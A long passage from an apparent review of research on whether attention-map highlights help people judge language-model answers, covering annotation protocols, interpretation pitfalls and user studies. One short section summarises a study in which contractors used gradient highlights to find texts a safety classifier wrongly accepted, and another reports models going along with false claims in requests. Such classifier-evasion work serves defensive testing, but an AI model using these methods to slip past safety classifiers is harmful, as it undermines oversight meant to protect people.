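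Attention can match gaze for reasons unrelated to the task. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one. Reading time correlated with word length at 0.43. The researchers also summed attention over each word's tokens, which favours long words. Word length alone could therefore explain some of the match between people and models, and comparing words of the same length would test this. The researchers also reported each model's best-matching layer, which makes the match look closer than it would for a layer chosen in advance.

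BERT models matched gaze better than the text-generating models did, and Llama 3 and 3.1 matched it less well than Llama 2. A model can process a text well without distributing its attention the way people distribute their reading time, so a lower match in a newer model isn't a sign that its attention has become less faithful.

### A short protocol

For a study of whether attention maps make sense to people, the following steps deal with most of these problems.

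1. Ask one question per task, and say in the instructions what the colours measure. Tell annotators that the model may have used odd words and that they shouldn't rate the words they would have chosen themselves. If the study also collects the annotators' own marks, collect them before showing any colours. Tocchetti, Naldi and Brambilla (2025), in *Web-Based Human-centred Explainability of NLP Tasks With Rationale Mapping Theory*, warn that people may follow highlighted suggestions without thinking.

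2. Start with a few practice items and explain the expected answers. Tocchetti and colleagues used a tutorial and three partly completed exercises with sample solutions. Their participants then needed almost 7 minutes per question-answering item to mark and link the relevant text, so 200 such items would take one person about 23 hours. Judging a finished map should be much quicker, but a pilot should measure the time.

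3. Add trap items with an obvious answer, such as a line that tells the annotator which rating to choose. Schuff and colleagues placed three at random positions in the last two thirds of their study, where attention is likely to fade, and replaced the one worker who failed them all. Decide in advance how many failures lead to exclusion.

4. Show the items in a different random order to each annotator, but keep the colours of each item the same for everyone. Schuff and colleagues also gave each worker new random colours, which suited a study of perception but makes it impossible to measure agreement about a particular map.

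5. Make half of the items permuted controls, with the same set of weights as the real map in a different order. Don't tell annotators which items these are, and don't show anyone both versions of the same passage.

6. Hide any sign of whether the model's answer is correct. Annotators can often work this out from the passage, so include enough wrong answers to report the two groups separately.

7. Report the approval rates for real and permuted items, and kappa within each group. With 100 items per group, a gap like the one between 84 and 12 per cent is unmistakable. A comparison of two scoring methods with approval rates of 84 and 79 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would need many more items.

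## Reading the coloured text for signs of model behaviour

An annotator who reads the colours correctly still has to work out what they indicate about the model. Five patterns are common in question answering, and each has an obvious explanation and at least one alternative. The table uses the bridge item, with the passage "The bridge opened in 1932." and the question "When did the bridge open?"

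| Dark on the map | Tempting reading | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, "1932" | The model took its answer from this word | The model attends to the evidence even when it answers from memory or gets the answer wrong | Change the year to 1947 and see whether the answer changes with it |
| A word shared with the question, "bridge" | The model worked out which sentence is relevant | Some heads look up matching words | Add "The bridge café opened in 1947" |
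| A name or rare word, such as "Sydney" in a longer passage | The model used what the passage says about it | The name alone triggers a memorised answer | Replace the name with a description, and ask the original question without the passage |
| The full stop | The weight is noise | The full stop holds information about the sentence, or acts as an attention sink | Swap in the full stop's vector from a passage that says 1947 |
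| Every word about equally | The model used the whole passage, or had no idea | Averaging hid a few heads that attend to one word | Look at the heads separately, then switch off the ones that find the answer |

Every check involves changing something and running the model again, because the competing explanations predict the same colours.

### Weight on the answer

Words that contain the answer are often dark even when the model answers wrongly, so dark shading on them is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) measured attention in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at the first token of the response. They averaged the attention weights across the heads in each layer, then across the tokens in each sentence. In the deeper layers, sentences containing the evidence received far more attention per token than the rest of the context, whether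 or not the model answered correctly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that answer questions about images.

Liu and colleagues then tried to help the models by putting text markers around the sentences that received the most attention in the last half of the layers and asking the question again. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need two facts from different places, Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers rose from 58.9 to 68.5 per cent. Marking the whole context raised it only to 60.7 per cent. The attention weights had evidently located evidence that the model failed to use the first time, so they were a good guide to where the evidence was but not to whether the model had used it.

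Attention in the last layers can also come too late to affect the response. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examines requests that contain a false claim. When models went along with the claim, their late layers gave it 2 to 2.3 times as much attention as when they corrected it, but earlier layers had already determined the response. In the early layers, where the two kinds of response began to diverge, the claim received about 0.6 times as much attention when models went along with it as when they corrected it. A map of the last layer would therefore show more attention to the claim when the model failed to correct it.

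For questions with several steps, the layer an annotator views also affects which evidence looks important. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) reports that models tend to attend first to the paragraph needed for one step and then, in later layers, to the paragraph needed for the step that depends on it, so a map of a single layer may show only part of the evidence.

Annotators can also compare maps of correct and incorrect answers. If the relevant words are equally dark in both groups, annotators can't use the shading to tell which answers to trust.

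### Words that the question and passage share

Some attention heads work much like a search for the question's words. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much attention they directed from the words of a question to its answer in a long text, and kept the top 16. When a question word also occurred in the text, these heads put 9.0 per cent of that word's attention on the tokens right after the matches, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other heads. The top heads in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching word itself instead.

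For the bridge item, Llama's heads would therefore tend to darken "opened", the word after "bridge", while Qwen's would darken "bridge" itself. An annotator might see two different strategies in these maps, although both models are looking up the same word.

The lookup also affects the answers. Ma and colleagues switched off the 16 heads while Llama answered questions about texts of 32,000 tokens, and its score fell from 82.5 to 54.4. Switching off random sets of 16 heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. This is much better evidence of reliance than dark colours, but it applies to heads and doesn't show that a particular word caused a particular answer.

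Matching fails when the evidence forms a chain. If a text states that A is 7, B equals A and C equals B, a question that mentions 7 matches only the first statement. Ma and colleagues used the heads to select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread, and the selection never included all five statements of a chain. When they supplied the missing statements, Llama could follow the chains, and its score on these questions rose from 35.8 to 98.8.

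At least some of the heads must respond to related meanings as well as identical words. Ma and colleagues tested them on NoLiMa, where the question and the evidence share no words, and the heads' selections gave a score of 34.8, compared with 9.0 for an ordinary word search. This result suggests that the paper's conclusion that the heads miss evidence sharing no token with the question is too strong.

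The café sentence in the table tests whether word matching has misled the model. It contains "bridge" and "opened" but gives the wrong year, so a model that answers "1947" has matched words without regard to their meaning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that such distracting sentences caused earlier reading-comprehension models to fail. If the model still answers "1932", the annotator can also reword the question as "What year did traffic first cross?", which removes the match.

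### Attention between question and passage

In *Multilingual Multi-Aspect Explainability Analyses on Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether links between question and passage mattered in BERT-type readers. These older models respond by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage, and every token can attend to every other. The researchers divided the attention map into four zones and switched them off one at a time. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on SQuAD, a set of English questions about Wikipedia passages.

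| Zone switched off | Off in training and use | Off in use only | Ten largest weights off, in use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| Question attends to question | 76.4 | 40.5 | 65.3 |
| Question attends to passage | 79.9 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Passage attends to question | 12.8 | 4.4 | 45.8 |
| Passage attends to passage | 34.4 | 6.9 | 78.4 |

Attention from the passage to the question mattered most, and attention from the question to the passage mattered least. A Chinese dataset gave the same result. This is a problem for displays, because shading the passage by how much the question attends to it seems the natural way to show a search for the answer.

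The collapse probably happens because these models compute the start and end scores from the vectors at the passage's positions, which get information about the question mainly by attending to it. Like the equal-weights experiments by Vashishth and colleagues, the collapse shows that the model needs this information but doesn't show which word led to an answer.

Cui and colleagues also switched off the largest weight in a zone, then only the second largest, and so on down to the tenth, and correlated accuracy with rank. A positive correlation means that switching off larger weights reduced accuracy more. On SQuAD, the correlation was 0.77 for the passage's attention to the question but only 0.16 for the question's attention to the passage. They conclude that attention is a "conditional explanation", whose value depends on the zone. This is reasonable for these models, although each correlation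 is based on only ten ranks.

Cui and colleagues' worked example shows how easy it is to read too much into an attention map. In a one-sentence passage, a book lies on a desk and a pen on a chair, and the question is where the pen is. In layer 12, the last layer, "where" attended to both "on the desk" and "on the chair". They had picked the heads in the illustration by hand. They had also found that switching off attention in layer 12 barely affected accuracy, so the model could answer about as accurately without the weights in that map.

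Generative models attend only to earlier tokens. When the passage comes first, it can't attend to the question, so the zone that mattered most in BERT is empty. When the question comes first, it can't attend to the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) measures the effect of order on multiple-choice questions. When the context came after the answer options, the options couldn't attend to it, and performance fell almost to the level without any context. An empty zone may therefore result from the order of the prompt, not from which evidence the model used.

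Switching off a zone can also understate its importance. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question in vision-language models, but the question still influenced the answer because early layers had already copied its content to the punctuation and other tokens in between.

### Punctuation and layer-by-layer maps

In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a student seminar report, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) mapped which tokens were highlighted at each of the 12 layers of a BERT question-answering model. The model was asked "when did beyonce start becoming popular?" and correctly answered "late 1990s". The first layers highlighted the separator tokens and then the punctuation, and later layers highlighted words related to the question. The name "beyonce" was prominent up to layer 4, lost its highlight at layer 5 and regained it in the last layers. They suggest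 that the model looks for the answer in the middle layers and then checks it against the question.

The colours show DeepLIFT scores, although they are described as attention. DeepLIFT traces a prediction back through the layers and gives each token a positive or negative contribution. In the map for the output, only "late 1990s" stands out, which was almost inevitable because the scores explain why the model chose those start and end words. The idea that the model checks its answer rests on a single example. To test it, researchers could erase "beyonce" in the last layers and see whether the answer changes.

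*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar sequence in the attention weights of a generative model, Llama 2 7B. For the question "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the start marker and punctuation received most of the attention in the early layers, and words such as "sport" and "Japan" gained weight in the middle ones. Averages over the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, show the same change. Content words gained attention in layers 5 to 16, lost it in layers 17 to 27 and gained it again in the last four.

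Wu and colleagues then blocked attention to punctuation in the early layers and to content words in the middle layers, and the answer changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". This shows that the blocked attention mattered, but not which part of it mattered. Their punctuation group also includes the start marker, a typical attention sink. When they blocked one group at a time on another test, blocking punctuation caused the larger losses, and they suspect that the start marker was responsible. Blocking the question mark but not the start marker would separate their effects.

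Other evidence also suggests that punctuation can hold information. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a program to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's vectors. It did best with punctuation and words like "the", and worst with nouns. Deleting punctuation lowered four models' accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points on questions about 4,000-token texts, but by about 1 point on short exam questions. As in other removal tests, part of the loss may occur because the remaining text is odd.

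Swapping vectors avoids this problem because the text stays intact. The annotator runs the model on "The bridge opened in 1947." and copies the vector at its full stop into the run for the original passage. If the answer changes to "1947", the vector at the full stop held the year. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) applies such swaps layer by layer. In a DeepSeek model, swapping the first sentence stopped having much effect at layer 4, the same layer where swapping its full stop had the most effect. This suggests that information from the sentence had moved to the full stop. The result depends on the model and layer, so a dark full stop is worth testing but doesn't prove that the model stored anything there.

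### Evenly spread weight

A map may have no dark words only because the program averaged too many heads. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that only a small share of heads in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models could retrieve distant tokens. The rest relied mostly on nearby text or attention sinks, and an average over all heads mainly reflects these heads.

Ma and colleagues measured how much the choice of attention heads matters. They used attention to score long texts and checked whether the answer was among the 2,048 tokens selected. Scores from all heads together did far worse than an ordinary word search. In texts of 128,000 tokens, scores from 16 selected heads found the answer for 80.9 per cent of questions, compared with 69.3 per cent for the word search.

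To find the right heads, annotators need some items with known answers. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes a method that counts how often a head gives its largest weight to the answer token the model is copying at that moment. This method can miss heads that find evidence the model paraphrases. The useful layers also differ between models. In the Qwen3 models, almost all the retrieving heads were in the latter half, while Ma and colleagues' two best heads in Llama were in layer 2. If no head finds the answer in an item, an even map is better evidence that the model didn't look it up, though other parts of the model could still have passed it on.

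A model's reliance on attention can also be spread out. When Cui and colleagues switched off zones in ALBERT, a BERT-type model that uses the same parameters in every layer, the damage was spread much more evenly across layers and heads than in BERT.

### Names, rare words and trivia writers

A dark name may mean that the model has identified who or what the text is about, or only that it has learned which answer usually goes with that name. In one collection of quiz questions, the word "martensite" appears only when the answer is steel, so a model can answer correctly without having learned anything else about metals.

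Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, asked trivia writers to find and remove such giveaways. The questions were for Quizbowl, a competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As the writers typed a question, an interface showed the model's current top five guesses, where in the question the model first got the answer right, and the text with the important words highlighted. The writers aimed for questions that people could answer but the model couldn't, or could answer only later in the question.

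The interface showed highlights from two models, and neither set came from attention. One model was a search engine, which highlighted words that matched its stored text. The other was a recurrent neural network, whose highlights came from gradients that approximate the effect of removing a word.

In one example, the writer starts a question about Johannes Brahms with the clue that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the pieces behind the "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the system answers correctly almost at once. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", after which the system answers Chopin. When the writer adds the title of the variations in a later sentence, the system answers Brahms again. The writer then gives the title in German, and the system fails, though a knowledgeable player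 can still work out the answer.

The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 authors, 807 written against the search engine and 406 against the neural network. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues asked experienced players to answer 60 of them mixed with 60 ordinary ones. The players got 89.7 per cent of the new questions right and 84.2 per cent of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new ones earlier.

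The questions were much harder for models, including a simple neural network that the writers never saw. This network, which averages word vectors, answered 54.1 per cent of ordinary questions correctly but only 32.4 per cent of those written against the search engine. The writers had therefore found weaknesses that different models shared. Questions written against the recurrent network didn't transfer as well, since the search engine answered them about as accurately as ordinary ones.

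Names seem to be part of the reason. In ordinary questions, 46 per cent of the names also appeared in training questions with the same answer. The share fell to 35 per cent in questions written against the search engine, but only to 44 per cent in those written against the neural network. Wallace and colleagues also sorted a sample of 100 questions by what made them hard. Paraphrase was the most common cause, in 38 per cent, followed by clues the models had never seen, in 26 per cent.

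In the edit histories, writers often changed the highlighted words, with mixed results. In a question about conic sections, a writer deleted a phrase containing the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" and added a clue that the search engine associated with spheres. The search engine then answered "Sphere", although the added clue may have contributed as much to this as the deletion. Another writer stopped the search engine from answering correctly by replacing the highlighted "molecules" with "species".

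A third writer, working on a question about the American politician Huey Long, replaced several highlighted words and described one of Long's supporters as "a Catholic priest and radio show host" instead of naming him. The neural network still answered correctly, and the writer gave up. The model probably had enough other clues, but a list of individually important words can't show that.

In interviews, writers said the interface was most useful for revealing clues that had become clichés. One hadn't realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a standard clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it immediately.

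Misleading highlights did little harm in this setting, because the writers could test each edit immediately and lost only that edit. An annotator who only looks at a map may keep the wrong idea. The fall from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent is evidence for the whole interface and can't be credited to the colours alone, because all the writers also saw the model's guesses and there was no comparison group without highlights.

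### The AdvScore interface

A later project, described in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024), kept the live feedback but changed the highlights. In its spring 2023 writing competition, five expert writers produced 399 questions. The interface showed the Wikipedia page for the intended answer in the centre. Beside it, one panel showed the sentences that two search systems retrieved for the question, and another showed answers from two language models, DistilBERT and T5.

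The writing box highlighted the words most likely to change the model's prediction if replaced. In a question about Apple, it highlighted "company", so the writer could try replacing that word. If the intended answer came first in the panel of retrieved sentences, the writer could also rephrase the clue that had matched. Editors and players later removed ambiguous or faulty questions, leaving 182.

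Sung and colleagues also introduced AdvScore, a measure of whether a question is hard for models without being unfair to people:

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa)$$

Here μ is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the estimated chance that a skilled model does. δ measures how much the estimated chances differ among expert players, and κ measures how well the question separates strong from weak participants. A question that models answer more easily than people gets a negative score. The new set averaged 0.31, and the *Trick Me If You Can* questions averaged 0.13.

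When Sung and colleagues used only models from 2020, the older questions scored highest of the four sets compared, but their score fell sharply as newer models were added. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 80 per cent of these questions correctly after only 60 per cent of the clues. Newer models may reason better, or may have seen the published questions in training. Either way, a trigger word that annotators find in one model needs to be tested again in the next.

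After each sentence, the interface for *GRACE* shows the writer GPT-3.5's guess, its confidence and whether it would interrupt to answer. This feedback shows what the model does with the text so far, so the writer has no importance scores to interpret, but it doesn't identify the word that gave the answer away.

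## Measuring whether the display improves people's work

The trivia writers could tell at once whether an edit had worked, because they could see whether the model still answered correctly. Most people who use token-importance displays have goals that are harder to check, such as grading faster, catching more wrong answers or predicting what a model will do next. A study can measure at least five outcomes, and a display can improve one while making another worse.

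| Outcome | Measure | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how helpful the display was | People can like a display that doesn't help them |
| Speed | Time per decision | People may be checking less |
| Accuracy | Share of decisions that are right | Accepting everything works well if the model is usually right |
| Detection of model errors | Share of wrong answers that people reject | Rejecting everything gives a perfect score |
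| Prediction of the model's behaviour | Share of guesses that match the model's output on new items | People may know the task without understanding the model |

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, someone who accepts every answer is right 90 per cent of the time but catches no errors, while someone who rejects every answer catches all ten errors but is right only 10 per cent of the time. Researchers who study error detection therefore often use a set of answers in which half are wrong, and report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

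### Liking and performance

How much people like a display is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is a poor substitute for the others. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers accepted or rejected a system's answers to factual questions. Some heard only the answer. Others also got the system's confidence, or its confidence and supporting text from Wikipedia. In every group that got more than the answer, at least 80 per cent of people called the responses helpful. These ratings hardly differed between most of the groups, although the accuracy of people's decisions ranged from 68 to 78 per cent. Among those who heard only the answer, half called the responses helpful, but the group's decisions were right only 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

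One likely reason is that people who accept a wrong answer often never find out, so the mistake can't lower their rating of the display. Ratings also can't measure how faithful the display is. Low ratings are equally hard to interpret, because the medical experts who found highlighted words unhelpful may have worked better, worse or equally well with them.

### Catching wrong answers

The same experiment is better evidence about error detection. It had seven groups of 75 people, and each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

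| What people received | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2 | – |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1 | – |
| Answer, confidence and a supporting sentence | 75.6 | 74.7 |
| Answer, confidence and a supporting passage | 70.4 | 77.6 |
| Answer, confidence and a written summary | 71.3 | – |

A single sentence helped listeners more than a whole passage did. Nearly 65 per cent of those who heard the passage found it too long, while more than 85 per cent of those who saw it on screen found it the right length. Researchers should therefore test a display in the form people will use.

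People still accepted 30 per cent of the wrong answers when they could read the passage, compared with 40 per cent when they heard only the answer and the system's confidence. Most of the mistakes came from text that sounded plausible but didn't support the answer. Another 30 to 35 per cent came from words that the question and the text shared. For example, the system answered 30 when asked how many baseball teams play in the National League. According to its evidence, 30 teams play in two leagues, with 15 in each, but many people saw "30" close to "National League" and accepted the answer. A display of attention heads that match question words to the passage could darken the same phrase, and the colours would then reinforce the mistake.

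Two features of the study probably make explanations look more useful than a heat map would be. First, González and colleagues left out questions where the system was right but the text didn't justify its answer. Second, the supporting text gave people new information, while a heat map usually colours a passage they can already read. Many of those who read the passage asked for key items to be highlighted, but this only shows that they would like highlighting.

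*QED* (2020) comes closer to testing highlights. Raters judged 50 right and 50 wrong answers, some of them with marks that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage. People added the marks by hand to imitate a system that reasons this way, so the marks were probably cleaner than a real model's scores. Even so, González and colleagues call the improvement in error detection marginal.

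### Highlights that make wrong answers look right

Highlights can also make people worse at catching errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, which prompts a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts and then tag the same facts in its step-by-step answer. The tags appear on screen as coloured highlights. The model writes the tags as part of its text, so the colours do not represent attention weights.

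The researchers had 63 students each check ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw answers with the tags removed.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

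Students with highlights were about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent without highlights. The results varied a lot between students. If the groups were about equal in size, the increase in wrong answers accepted probably wasn't due to chance, though the gain on right answers could easily have been.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still raise overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. From their figures, this would require the model to be right more than about 75 per cent of the time:

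$$5.7\,c > 17.4\,(1-c) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 0.75$$

Here *c* is the share of answers that are right, and 5.7 and 17.4 are the percentage-point gain on right answers and loss on wrong ones. The calculation weights both kinds of mistake equally. In medicine, accepting a wrong answer may be much worse than double-checking a right one. If so, the highlights would be worth using only with a more accurate model.

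The risk probably also applies to attention maps, though the size of the effect may differ. In both displays, colour connects an answer to its apparent evidence, which can make it look as if someone has already checked the answer. Attention also often falls on relevant evidence when the model answers wrongly, so a wrong answer can come with a convincing map.

### Marking uncertain words, steps and answers

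*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether colours that signal doubt have the opposite effect. In the study, 192 people each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the model's responses were right and four were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before choosing yes or no.

One group saw no uncertainty marks. A second saw a heat map of the response, with darker red for words the model had given a lower probability. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step, and a fourth saw one score for the whole response.

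| Marks | Agreed with the model | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Whole response | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |

Marks on words made people agree with the model more. Agreement with wrong responses rose from about 52 to 57 per cent, and with right ones from about 83 to 89 per cent, so the marks didn't noticeably help people tell right responses from wrong ones. A likely explanation is that most words in a confident wrong answer stay pale, which makes the answer look reliable. The rise in agreement is modest, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so another study is needed to confirm it.

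Link clicks dropped more when reasoning steps were marked. People seem to have used the diagram instead of checking other sources. Accuracy, time and people's ratings of the system didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a study that measured only those outcomes would have missed this change.

Besides the level of detail, each group also had a different kind of graphic, and the scores came from different sources. The word marks came from the model's token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model how certain it was. The results therefore apply to these three displays, not to words, steps and whole responses in general.

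These colours are not attention weights either, but a heat map of those weights can also change how much people trust a model without making them more accurate. Researchers should therefore record what people check as well as what they decide.

Telling people what to do about a mark may help. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that groups doubtful content into items to inspect, ranks the items, explains the concern and offers possible responses. In a study with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient and less demanding than simple confidence cues did. Because the tool combines several aids, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

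### Grading with attention highlights

In *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested highlights that did come from attention. They trained BERT models to grade pupils' short answers from 0 to 3. They scored each word by averaging attention weights across heads, adding up the weights the word received from every word in the answer, and dividing by the answer's length. The score therefore reflects attention from the whole answer, not only from the position the model uses to compute the grade.

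In the first of two studies, 20 people with teaching experience graded 60 answers and marked the words that raised or lowered the quality. The researchers compared these with the words the models marked, using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.252, compared with 0.149 for randomly chosen words. If a person and a model each marked ten words, they would share about four, compared with between two and three if the words were chosen randomly.

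The overlap was higher for words that people thought had improved an answer (0.251) than for words that had made it worse (0.174). But it was almost the same when the person and the model were both right or both wrong about the grade (0.254) as when only one was right (0.248). Graders therefore can't use sensible-looking highlights to decide which of the model's grades to trust.

The second study was a randomised experiment with ten of the same people. Five saw highlighted words and five saw plain text, and each graded 24 answers. The researchers told the highlight group that a model had chosen the words and that some might not be useful.

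| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the official grades | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Average time per answer | 54.8 seconds | 42.2 seconds |

The agreement measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size. Grading a 3 as a 0 therefore counts nine times as much as grading it as a 2. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the highlights can improve accuracy, but with about 120 grades per group, a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

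The highlights also made grading 30 per cent slower. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people read more carefully because they had to decide whether to believe the marks. That is plausible, but with only five people per group, one or two slow graders could explain much of the difference. Any marks might make people slow down and read more closely, and the study had no group with randomly highlighted words, so even a clear improvement in accuracy wouldn't have shown that the attention weights caused it.

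The graders rated the highlights 3.0 out of 5 for whether the words were important and 3.8 for usefulness. They evidently found some highlights useful even when they doubted that the words were important, perhaps because the highlights prompted them to reread the answer.

### Finding failures in a safety classifier

Highlights seem more promising when people can test their ideas immediately. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to look for texts that a safety classifier wrongly accepted. Their interface suggested replacement words and highlighted in yellow the tokens to which the classifier was most sensitive, measured by the size of the gradient for each token's vector.

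The table shows the average time to find a failure, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The hardened classifier had been trained on earlier failures.

| Classifier | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| Hardened | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The tools cut the time contractors took to find a failure by 35 per cent with the original classifier and 41 per cent with the hardened one. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without the tools. Speed is a meaningful outcome because the time counts only when a contractor finds a failure, so people can't look faster by checking less.

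The contractors always received the highlights and the word suggestions together, so nobody knows how much the highlights contributed. The suggestions alone might explain the whole saving. Ziegler and colleagues would have needed two more groups to find out, one with only highlights and one with only suggestions. The scores came from gradients, so the result also isn't evidence about attention.

### Teaching someone to predict the model

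An explanation might also help people learn how a model behaves, so that they can later predict its output without seeing any colours. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested this mostly with other models as learners. The "teacher" was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5 per cent accuracy. A "student" model learned from reviews labelled with the teacher's predictions, in which the highest-scoring 10 per cent of tokens were marked. It then predicted the teacher's output on new, unmarked reviews.

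Leaving out the marks during the final test prevents a method from scoring well by encoding the teacher's verdict in them. Suppose a method marks the first words of every positive review and the next words of every negative one. Anyone who sees the marks can tell the verdict from their position without learning how the teacher reached it. Pruthi and colleagues included this trick as a control, along with randomly marked words.

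The table shows how often two of the students matched the teacher. The BERT student learned to direct its attention towards the marked words. The BiLSTM student had no attention layer and learned to predict the marks as a second task. LIME, one of the methods, fits a simple model to the teacher's outputs on altered copies of a text.

| Marks during training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
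|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| The position trick | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that attention was the most effective method overall, and the BiLSTM result shows that a student doesn't need an attention layer to benefit. But that student gained 7 points with attention and 4.7 with random marks, so predicting any marks at all seems to have helped it. Attention was 2.3 points better than random marks there, and 1.9 points better with 8,000 reviews.

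The ranking of methods also depends on what is measured. LIME did best in two removal tests but was among the least useful methods for the students. It probably has an advantage in removal tests because it learns from texts with missing words. Attention did well on both kinds of measure, which is moderately good evidence for using it with this teacher. But the students' gains don't establish faithfulness, because the teacher is usually right, and marks on words that reveal a reviewer's opinion would help a student even if the teacher had relied on other words.

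People didn't show the same benefit. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews that came with the teacher's verdicts and had words already marked, then predicted its verdicts on 20 reviews without marks. Their accuracy was 69 per cent after seeing attention marks, 68 per cent with LIME and 75 per cent with random marks. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the gap between attention and random marks was about one review in 20. With ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but its results give no sign that attention marks helped.

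The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them. Otherwise, people could have predicted the teacher's answers well just by judging the reviews themselves. The researchers suggest letting people try their own inputs in future studies, because a few fixed examples may not be enough to learn how a model behaves.

### Planning a comparison with enough people

To test whether an attention map helps people check answers, a study needs at least three groups: one that sees plain text, one that sees the real map, and one that sees a map with the same weights shuffled among the words. If the real and shuffled maps help equally, any benefit comes from the colours rather than the weights. A fourth group could see removal scores in the same display, to test whether they help more than attention weights.

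Half of the answers should be wrong, and the main outcomes should be how often people accept right and wrong answers. Time, web searches and ratings are useful additional measures. Researchers should choose the main outcomes before collecting data, because with enough measures, one will probably improve by chance.

Suppose people accept 40 per cent of wrong answers with plain text, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent. They would need about 350 judgements of wrong answers in each group, or 35 people judging ten wrong answers each. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so if the average correlation between a person's judgements is 0.1, they would need about 67 people per group.
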